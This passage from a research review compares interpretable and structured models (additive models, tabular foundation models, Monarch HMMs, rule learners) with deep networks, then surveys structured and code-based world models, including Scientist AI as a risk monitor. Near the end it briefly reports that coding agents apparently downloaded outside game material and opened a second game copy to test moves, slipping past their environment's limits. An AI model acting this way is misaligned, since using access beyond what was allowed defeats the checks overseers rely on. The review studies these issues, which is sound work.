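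Liyanage and Thayasivam give three examples from the documentation of the software package that contains EBM. EBM had an AUC of 0.928 and XGBoost 0.927 for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Both scored 0.981 for detecting card fraud. For heart disease, EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851, but plain logistic regression scored 0.895, so EBM's curves added little on that table.

### Choosing among readable models

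Billa and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 216 real datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. Their results show how much the choice of readable model matters, but they can't measure the shortfall against black boxes because the study didn't test any. On the 137 tables with numerical outcomes, EBM ranked first and plain linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had only a slight advantage, and most other methods performed too similarly to rank reliably.

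Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came close to EBM on numerical outcomes, and a pairwise test found no significant difference between the two. However, its relative performance fell as the tables grew longer. More search time didn't help, and the formulas stayed very small, so Billa and colleagues suspect that the penalty on long formulas was too strict. If so, the method lost accuracy by keeping its formulas short.

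Some readable models also take much longer to train. GOSDT, which searches for provably optimal trees, took about 100 times as long as the greedy method and produced smaller, slightly less accurate trees. IGANN, an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks, was the slowest classifier. Symbolic regression ran for the full 300 seconds that Billa and colleagues allowed. These training times are manageable for an organization that trains one model a month, but harder to accept for one that must retrain thousands of times.

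### Networks trained on other tables

Since 2025, the strongest competition on tables has come from foundation models. TabPFN, the best-known family, consists of Transformers pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. To make a prediction, the network takes the training rows and the new row together as input. Its weights stay fixed, so users don't have to train or tune anything.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version with 220 million parameters that handles up to a million rows. On TabArena it had an Elo rating of 1866, compared with 1474 for RealMLP and 1404 for LightGBM, even though both were tuned and ensembled. By the Elo formula, it should beat LightGBM about 93% of the time. A slower version that uses extra computation at prediction time reached 1910.

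Prior Labs did not include EBM in these tables, and its Elo ratings don't match those from 2025 because Elo depends on which models compete. LightGBM, for example, was rated 1532 in the earlier report. Improvability allows a rough comparison. It was 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for LightGBM, so LightGBM's error was about 11% larger. EBM's error in 2025 was about 7% larger than LightGBM's, and multiplying the two ratios puts it about 19% above that of TabPFN-3.5. Where TabPFN-3.5 scores an AUC of 0.900, EBM would score about 0.881.

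This estimate treats averages as if they applied to a typical table. It may exaggerate the gap, because tiny differences count heavily on tables that the best models have almost solved. Prior Labs points to two such tables, with AUCs above 0.997. Even so, the gap has grown since 2025 because the networks improved. Training on other tables apparently gives them a useful prior about what tables look like, which an EBM trained on a single table lacks.

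Foundation models don't perform best on every kind of table. On BeyondArena, a benchmark with harder conditions, tuned conventional networks still lead on very large tables. They also lead when the test rows come from a later period or from a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital, though TabPFN-3.5 matches the best models on such tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs' comparison included boosted trees and networks but no EBM, so it doesn't show how well additive models would predict for a new hospital.

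A foundation model can have a readable last step. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the final layer with a weighted average of the training outcomes:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i .$$

A model can predict a patient's chance of returning to the hospital by averaging the outcomes of three earlier patients, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the first two returned, the predicted chance is 80%. A doctor can look up those three records and judge whether they are relevant. Miftachov and colleagues measure how many records a prediction effectively uses by the perplexity of the weights, which is 100 if 100 records count equally. On 55 datasets, their model performed about as well as other foundation models. But an opaque Transformer still determines which patients count as similar, and the prototype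 networks for images have the same limitation.

### A cheaper transition table for text

Nobody has a competitive readable model of raw text, so the best measurements are of tractable models. In a hidden Markov model with $h$ latent states, most of the computation comes from the transition table. Updating the state probabilities takes $h^2$ multiplications per token, so doubling the number of states quadruples the computation.

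Zhang and colleagues reduced this cost by replacing the table with a Monarch matrix, a product of two sparse tables. Suppose each state has a two-part number $(i,j)$, and each part has $\sqrt{h}$ possible values. A move to state $(k,l)$ then takes two steps:

$$p(k,l \mid i,j) = a(k \mid i,j)\; b(l \mid j,k).$$

The first step chooses the first part of the new state, and the second step chooses its second part. Each step has $\sqrt{h}$ options for each of $h$ combinations, so together they take $2h^{3/2}$ multiplications. With 10,000 states, each labeled by two numbers from 0 to 99, that is 2 million multiplications instead of 100 million. The model can still move from any state to any other, but it can't represent some patterns of transition because the new second part can't depend directly on the old first part.

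The largest ordinary HMM that Zhang and colleagues trained had $2^{15}$ (32,768) states and needed about 1.07 billion multiplications per character. The Monarch HMM with $2^{19}$ (524,288) states has 16 times as many states but needs about 30% fewer multiplications, the 760 million mentioned earlier.

They compared both with diffusion models on text8, the English text reduced to 27 characters, and on the One Billion Word dataset:

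| Model | text8, bits per character | One Billion Word, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HMM | 1.69 | 320.78 |
| Monarch HMM | 1.57 | 190.34 |
| D3PM, a diffusion model from 2021 | at most 1.61 | at most 137.9 |
| SEDD, a diffusion model from 2024 | at most 1.47 | at most 40.24 |

The diffusion models' scores are upper limits because these models can't compute exact likelihoods, whereas an HMM can. The true gaps may therefore be larger than the table shows.

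On text8, the Monarch HMM is at least 0.10 bits per character behind SEDD. That sounds small, but it adds up to about 26 bits over a passage of 256 characters. On average, in the logarithmic sense, SEDD gives a real passage about 50 million times as much probability. On the One Billion Word dataset the difference is at least

$$\log_2 \frac{190.34}{40.24} \approx 2.24 \text{ bits per token},$$

or about 287 bits over a passage of 128 tokens. The switch from an ordinary HMM to a Monarch HMM gained 0.75 bits per token, a third of the distance that remains.

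Zhang and colleagues took the diffusion scores from earlier papers, so the perplexity comparison is exact only if those papers used the same 8,192-token vocabulary. If the diffusion model used a larger vocabulary, its average token was probably longer and harder to predict, which would make the real gap wider. The text8 comparison doesn't have this problem, because everyone uses the same 27 characters.

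The gap is probably smaller when predicting characters than when predicting words, because much of the task is spelling. After "becaus", an HMM and a Transformer can both predict "e". Choosing the next word depends more on earlier context, which HMMs handle poorly for the reasons Zhao and colleagues investigated.

The comparison also omits the strongest kind of text model, a Transformer that predicts one token at a time. Transformer-XL scored 1.08 bits per character on text8 in 2019. The Monarch HMM, which came six years later, is about half a bit per character worse, although the conditions weren't equal because Transformer-XL used longer stretches of earlier text. Current language models are far larger than any of these networks, but their developers rarely report scores on such old test sets.

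### What limits further growth

Adding states kept improving the HMM, but slowly. Going from $2^{15}$ ordinary states to $2^{19}$ Monarch states improved it by 0.12 bits per character, about 0.03 per doubling. With the same number of states, an HMM with a full transition table always predicted better than a Monarch HMM, but the gap shrank quickly as the models grew, so restricting the transitions seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in large models.

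Better starting values also helped. A Monarch matrix has the same form as the result of multiplying smaller HMMs together, so Zhang and colleagues trained three small HMMs and used their product as a starting point. For a version with three sparse tables and $2^{15}$ states, this lowered the loss by 0.07, from 1.88 to 1.81 bits per character. Doubling the states from $2^{14}$ had lowered it by 0.10. The gain from better starting values is further evidence that ordinary training leaves some capacity unused.

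Memory is now a tighter limit than computation. Training has to store the probability of every state at every position. At $2^{18}$ states and a batch of 128 passages, an ordinary HMM needs 288 gigabytes of GPU memory and the Monarch version needs 65. Splitting the transition into three or four steps saves more computation but raises the memory to 96 or 128 gigabytes, because the program also stores the results between steps. It may be possible to reduce memory use, since Zhang and colleagues could ignore up to 90% of the states at each position without much loss.

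The HMM does have a large advantage in speed. It generates 256 characters in 0.017 seconds, about 200 times as fast as D3PM.

### Images, one patch at a time

On photographs, even the best circuits trail networks from 2017. Zhang and colleagues applied Monarch matrices to a hidden Chow-Liu tree with 16,384 states per hidden variable, and obtained these scores in bits per dimension:

| Model | 32-by-32 images | 64-by-64 images |
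|---|---|---|
| Monarch circuit (2025) | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| RealNVP (2017) | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow (2018) | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| VDM (2021) | 3.72 | 3.40 |

RealNVP and Glow are flows, networks that turn random noise into images through reversible steps, and VDM is a diffusion model. All four scores in each column refer to the full colors. For a 32-by-32 image, the difference between the circuit and VDM is

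$$(4.62 - 3.72) \times 3{,}072 \approx 2{,}765 \text{ bits}.$$

A compression program based on the circuit would produce files about 24% larger than one based on VDM.

Part of this difference arises because Zhang and colleagues, to save computation, cut each image into 8-by-8 patches and modeled each patch separately. The circuit therefore treats the 16 patches of a 32-by-32 image as independent, so a blue sky in one patch doesn't make blue more likely in the next. The networks model the whole image. Testing a network on isolated patches would show how much of the 2,765 bits comes from modeling patches separately.

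An earlier circuit that linked its patches did no better than the Monarch circuit, which has no such links. The earlier circuit joined 4-by-4 patches through a second circuit, took its starting parameters from a neural teacher, and scored 4.06 on images with simplified colors. The Monarch circuit started from random parameters and scored 4.01 on the same images. The two designs differ in too many ways to show that links don't matter, but the Monarch circuit clearly gained a lot from its extra states.

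Newer networks have widened the gap. In December 2024, Shuangfei Zhai and colleagues at Apple reported 2.99 bits per dimension on 64-by-64 images for TarFlow, a flow built from Transformers. That is 1.34 less than the Monarch circuit's result, a difference of about 16,500 bits per image.

### Rules for knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a "capital of" link from Lisbon to Portugal. To test a model, researchers hide some links and have it rank the possible answers. A common score is the share of questions where the correct answer ranks in the top ten.

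AnyBURL, a program from the University of Mannheim, learns rules such as "a person speaks a language if they live in a country where it is the official language". It estimates from the known facts how often each rule is right, and ranks each answer by the most reliable rule that supports it. Most competing neural models learn a list of numbers for each thing and each type of link, and use those numbers to score each possible fact.

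In 2021 Andrea Rossi and colleagues compared AnyBURL with many neural models. On a graph of about 14,500 people, places and other things from the database Freebase, AnyBURL put the right answer in its top ten 49% of the time, compared with 54% for TuckER, one of the best neural models. On a graph of word meanings, AnyBURL scored 56% and the neural model RotatE scored 57%. Later that year, Zhaocheng Zhu and colleagues reported that NBFNet, a network that combines information from all the paths between two things, scored 60% on the first graph and 67% on the second.

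Rules performed nearly as well as the first generation of neural models but clearly worse than the next. A person can check the rules behind any single answer, but reading the whole model is much harder because AnyBURL can learn a very large number of rules.

### What separates the small gaps from the large ones

Structured models do almost as well as deep networks on many tables, where a few dozen named columns each have a modest effect on a noisy outcome. This mostly agrees with Rudin's claim about data with meaningful columns. Knowledge graphs fit the pattern too, since people had already named the entities and relations before AnyBURL searched for rules.

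Structured models can trail deep networks even when a table's columns are meaningful. On the forest-cover table, where many terrain measurements interact, a model with pair terms was 19 percentage points behind a network. TabPFN-3.5 also beats older methods on tables whose columns all have names, because it uses what it learned from other tables. The number of columns that interact at once and the amount of relevant outside data therefore matter too, not only the names.

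The scores also make the gap look smaller on tables. When a model predicts one yes-or-no outcome per row, that outcome holds at most one bit, so always predicting 50% is at most one bit per row worse than perfect prediction. On images, the Monarch circuit is 0.9 bits worse than VDM per color value, and this difference adds up over the 3,072 related values in each small photograph.

The two kinds of test also use different kinds of structured model. A person can read an EBM but not the Monarch HMM, which has half a million unnamed states and is only tractable. The gaps of 2.24 bits per token and 2,765 bits per image therefore show how much performance is lost by requiring exact inference with today's circuits. A readable model of raw text or pixels would have to be far smaller, and would probably be much further behind.

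## Whether structured world models can grow beyond small games

To check a plan, a world model only has to predict what the plan would lead to. It can do this in terms of objects and events, without predicting every word or pixel. Some safety researchers hope to build such a model with causes and effects that people can read, and to make it cover much of the real world. The working examples so far mostly cover small games.

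### What Scientist AI would need

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads work on Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights them by probability. Each theory is a piece of a graph of causes and effects. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. In an ordinary language model, one network does both jobs, so nobody can inspect its world model separately from its answers.

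Scientist AI could be used to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose the limit for the probability of serious harm is 1%. If Scientist AI estimates 0.5% for an action, but its margin of error reaches 3%, the cautious choice is to block it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that learning an explicit world model should also take less data. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, and a program can use them to generate unlimited practice games, although playing well takes a large network. But people already knew the rules of Go, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach leads in games and simulations where the world model is given, but has generally been less successful where a system must learn it.

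They expect the theories to be readable because a preference for short theories favors many simple mechanisms with few variables each. The inference machine would be a neural network, and they accept that its answers will often remain uninterpretable. Another network would generate the theories. If no short theory fits, that network could instead propose the parameters of a specialized predictor, which would bring back the problem of interpreting a large model.

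*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes the design somewhat by making every variable a natural-language statement that is either true or false. A neural Predictor estimates how probable one statement is given others, either directly or through intermediate statements that a second learned component, the Explainer, suggests. The training data would record "a newspaper claimed that the bridge is safe" instead of "the bridge is safe", so that the system explains what people write without imitating it. Unlike the states of a learned HMM, these variables have names from the start, but someone still has to confirm that the Predictor uses the words as people do.

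The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but they have not measured either.

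They also give only a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the step that turns raw text into statements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, calls the argument a formal case resting on assumptions and mentions experiments that could test those assumptions. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. The evidence that a program can learn an explicit world model comes from much smaller systems.

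### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), from the company VERSES, learns a world model of a simple video game while playing it, without any neural network. It uses four mixture models, each of which sorts its input into groups and adds a new group when no existing one fits.

The first mixture model divides the picture into objects. A frame has 210 by 160 pixels, and AXIOM describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its color and two for its position. An object is a patch with a position, a color, a width and a height, and AXIOM assigns each pixel to the object that explains it best. If a blue ball appears in a scene with only a red paddle on a black background, its pixels fit neither, so AXIOM adds an object.

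The second groups objects into types by color and shape. What AXIOM learns about one blue ball then applies to every blue ball.

The third holds a library of motions that all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule, which computes an object's next state from weighted sums of the numbers in its current one. For a ball at height $y$ with vertical velocity $v$, two rules could be

$$\text{free flight: } (y, v) \to (y+v,\; v), \qquad \text{bounce: } (y, v) \to (y-v,\; -v).$$

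Each rule is simple, but a ball that switches between them can follow a complicated path. Engineers call this a switching linear dynamical system.

The fourth mixture model determines when to switch. It groups situations by the object's position, velocity and type, the type and distance of the nearest other object, the player's action, and the reward. One group might contain moments when the ball is about to touch the paddle, after which the bounce rule applies. Another might contain moments when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen and the player loses a point.

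All four models grow in the same way. Let $\ell_c$ be the log-probability of a new observation $x$ under group $c$, and $p_0(x)$ its probability under an empty new group. AXIOM adds a group if

$$\max_c \ell_c < \log p_0(x) + \log \alpha,$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes it add groups more readily. Every 500 frames, it also tries merging similar groups in the fourth model, and keeps a merger if the predictions of reward and motion get no worse. Suppose the player has lost the ball at three points along the bottom edge. AXIOM may start with three groups and merge them into one that covers the whole edge, including places where the ball has never landed.

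AXIOM chooses actions by simulating possible futures. It favors those with a high expected reward and those that would reduce its uncertainty about when the rules apply.

### Scores, sizes and the choice of games

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games against two deep networks. DreamerV3 learns a neural world model, and BBF learns which actions pay off without one. Each played for only 10,000 steps. The table gives the total reward, averaged over ten runs:

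| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM's lead is large in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. In Bounce and Impact, its lead over DreamerV3 is smaller than the variation between runs. AXIOM trails both networks in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues describe its scores as higher or on par in every game.

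Without merging, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, though it improved in Cross. Built-in knowledge also helped. When the researchers set by hand how close two objects must be to interact in each game, AXIOM scored −18 in Cross and −22 in Drive and beat both networks.

AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. AXIOM took roughly 270 to 550 milliseconds per step to learn and plan, while DreamerV3 took about 1,040. BBF, which does no planning, took 135.

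People can interpret much of what AXIOM learns because its designers fixed the meaning of the numbers that describe an object. For example, plotting the groups linked to lost points shows that they lie along the bottom of the screen. Wentworth's objection to unlabeled learned variables is therefore weaker here, but only because people chose the variables.

The researchers also chose the games, and VERSES describes the benchmark as replacing the "accidental idiosyncrasies of Atari with designed regularities". AXIOM assumes that objects are patches of one color that move in simple ways and react mainly to whatever is nearest. The games mostly satisfy these assumptions, and every object in them is a shape in a single color. A person in a photograph has many colors and a changing outline, so AXIOM's first mixture model would probably break the person into dozens of patches. Even in these games,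 when the researchers changed the objects' colors halfway through, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved.

The short test also favors AXIOM, because in games where the networks seemed no better than random after 10,000 steps, they improved with more practice. Heins and colleagues leave Atari and Minecraft to future work, while DreamerV3 had already learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. The results are good evidence that a structured model can learn faster than a network when its assumptions fit the game, but they don't show much about whether it can do so in richer worlds.

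### Four kinds of depth

Da Costa and colleagues propose a more general version of this approach, with HMMs for discrete processes and switching linear systems for continuous ones. The lead author also works at VERSES. Their framework leaves only four kinds of depth to choose:

- Temporal depth is the number of time steps.
- Hierarchical depth is the number of levels, from broad plans down to detailed movements.
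- Factorial depth is the number of features that vary independently, such as an object's position and color.
- Generalized depth is how much the model tracks about change, such as velocity and acceleration.

If each depth could take ten values, there would be 10,000 designs to try, far fewer than the possible graphs over even ten variables. But choosing a design doesn't fill in its details. If it has three levels, for example, a person or program must still work out how many states each level has and what they do.

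Da Costa and colleagues point to hierarchies of HMMs that generated video and jazz, and to models of robot and eye movements. But people wrote the structure of the movement models by hand. Their evidence for planning from pixels is AXIOM itself. They say the approach still needs tests in higher-dimensional environments.

Learning structure and parameters together is the core unsolved problem for structured world models, and AXIOM illustrates why it is difficult. AXIOM adds motion rules one at a time and never changes a rule's parameters after adding it. This works when the first few frames of a bounce reveal the whole rule. In a messier world, early rules could be slightly wrong, and later ones would have to compensate for their errors.

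### World models as programs

Another approach is to have a language model write the world model as code. Because the language model was trained on a large amount of code and many descriptions of how things behave, it can propose a sensible structure without searching through millions of alternatives. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game and some sample play, and had it write a Python simulator. An ordinary planning program then used the simulator to search for good moves. The researchers note that the planner can avoid illegal moves only if the simulator is correct.

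It is harder to write the simulator when nobody supplies the rules. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model watch less than a minute of an Atari game and write hundreds of small Python programs, each for one regularity. One program might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 if the player is on a platform and presses left. Each program gives a probability distribution over what happens next, and the model multiplies them:

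$$p(\text{next}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next})^{\theta_i}.$$

The system fits the weights $\theta_i$ to the observed play and drops programs with very low weights. Suppose the possible velocities are −2, 0 and 2. One program with weight 2 gives them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another with weight 1 gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. After multiplying and rescaling, −2 has a probability of 88%, 0 has 11% and 2 has 1%. As the agent collects more play data, the language model writes new programs and the system refits the weights.

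After at most 3,000 steps of its own play, the agent lost at Pong by an average of 12 points in a game to 21. PPO, a standard neural method, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. The agent did almost as well with three balls and three opponents as it did in standard Pong, although its demonstration had only one of each. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its rare rewards, the agent collected the first key and scored 100, while PPO still scored zero after 20 million steps.

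The model still predicted every moving object correctly in only 31% of random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, and planning succeeded in five of nine attempts.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) used a single program per game instead. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. For each game, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, wrote a Python model and tested whether the model reproduced everything seen so far. The agent then simplified the code, searched for a plan inside the model and carried it out in the real game. After each step, a separate program compared the predicted frame with the real one and stopped the plan at the first mismatch so that the agent could revise the model.

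The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. Its average score was 58%, on a scale that compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed eight games and scored 41%. The results varied a lot. On one game, GPT-5.4 completed four of six levels, while GPT-5.5 used 1,586 actions and completed none. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model early and keeps patching it.

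In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov's agent did much better, but he did not establish how much the explicit program contributed. His early tests suggested that simpler agents might do about as well, but he excluded those tests because their environment was flawed.

### Noise, images and many objects

Rodionov's games are deterministic, so one wrong prediction proves that the program is wrong. In a noisy world, even a perfect program would mispredict some frames, and the agent would keep stopping to fix a program that was already correct. PoE-World avoids this by predicting probabilities, but that makes it harder to tell whether a mismatch comes from a bad rule or from chance.

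Neither system learns from raw images. Rodionov's agent received each frame as a grid of text characters. PoE-World received a list of objects from a detection program, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair by hand for each game. They say this makes it infeasible to run PoE-World on all Atari games. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a system in which code keeps track of the world and a learned video model draws it realistically. Drawing a known world is easier than turning images into objects, which a system that observes the real world has to do, probably with a network.

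PoE-World can handle several objects, but it predicts each feature of each object separately, given the past. Suppose a random gust blows two balls together, either left or right. The model can learn that each ball goes left half the time, but it will predict that they move in opposite directions half the time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues add hard constraints that exclude impossible scenes, such as a player standing in mid-air. Without these constraints, planning succeeded in only two of nine attempts. Describing a crowd or a traffic jam would require many such constraints.

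### Readability as the program grows

The PoE-World model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code. An earlier system, WorldCoder, wrote fewer than 100 lines for the same game, but its model let the player fly around the map. Most of PoE-World's small programs are probably easy to read individually. But what the player does next depends on every program that applies and on all their weights, so a reader can't predict it from one program alone. Nobody seems to have tested how well people follow these models.

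Rodionov's agent repeatedly rewrites its code to replace special cases with general rules, which should make the code easier to read and its predictions more accurate. *Memento 3* (2026) adds a rulebook in plain language beside the code. In one example, the agent starts with the rule that a move produces a mirror image, then changes it to a clockwise rotation when a result contradicts it. It then rewrites the code and checks it against both the rulebook and the record of play. An inspector could start with the rulebook, but would have to trust that the code contains no special case that the rulebook leaves out.

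### Whether the opaque writer matters

A neural network that nobody can interpret wrote all of these programs. In principle, this wouldn't matter if we could check the programs as thoroughly as a proof checker checks a proof, testing every step regardless of who wrote it. But we can only test a world model against what someone has observed.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much a missing rule can weaken a planner. The test game has a tie-break rule that decides about half of all games between competent players but only 2.5% of games with random moves. A program without the rule predicted every sampled transition correctly and was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up in competent play. Yet a planner that used it won 40.4% of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% for one that used the true rules.

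If a rule matters in a share $r$ of random games and the test covers $N$ of them, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost of missing the rule} \times (1-r)^N.$$

With $r = 2.5\%$, a test of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time and a test of 200 games misses it 0.6% of the time. If the rule matters in only one game in 10,000, a test of 1,000 games misses it 90% of the time. This problem would be worst for a guardrail, because the disasters it should prevent are rare or have never happened.

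Showing the language model examples of the missing rule didn't help. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models he tested translate rules they are given and don't infer new ones. This is too strong as a general claim, since Rodionov's agent often worked out the rules of games without instructions. The time allowed may partly explain the difference. Aguilar Martín usually allowed at most five rounds of correction, while Rodionov's agent could work on a difficult game for up to two days. The amount of evidence the language model receives may matter too. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) includes at most eight failed predictions and 40 recent steps in each request for a revision, so the request could omit an important event from much earlier.

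Better tests can catch some of these errors. In a second game, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every time. Replacing one of 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. However, that player used the true rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the real world.

Someone who knows the game could also notice a missing tie-break by reading the code. This is an advantage over a neural world model, where the same person wouldn't know where to look. Reading the code works less well for finding a rule that nobody has thought of, or an error the writer deliberately hid in a rare case.

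The language model that writes the world model can also cause problems outside that program. In earlier versions of Rodionov's test environment, one agent appears to have downloaded outside material about a game, and another appears to have opened a second copy of the game to try out moves. An inspector who read only their world models would have missed both. Rodionov closed these loopholes, but his agent can still act in the game without going through the program that checks its predictions. It would be safer to have the language model write only the world model and leave the choice of actions to a planner that people can inspect.
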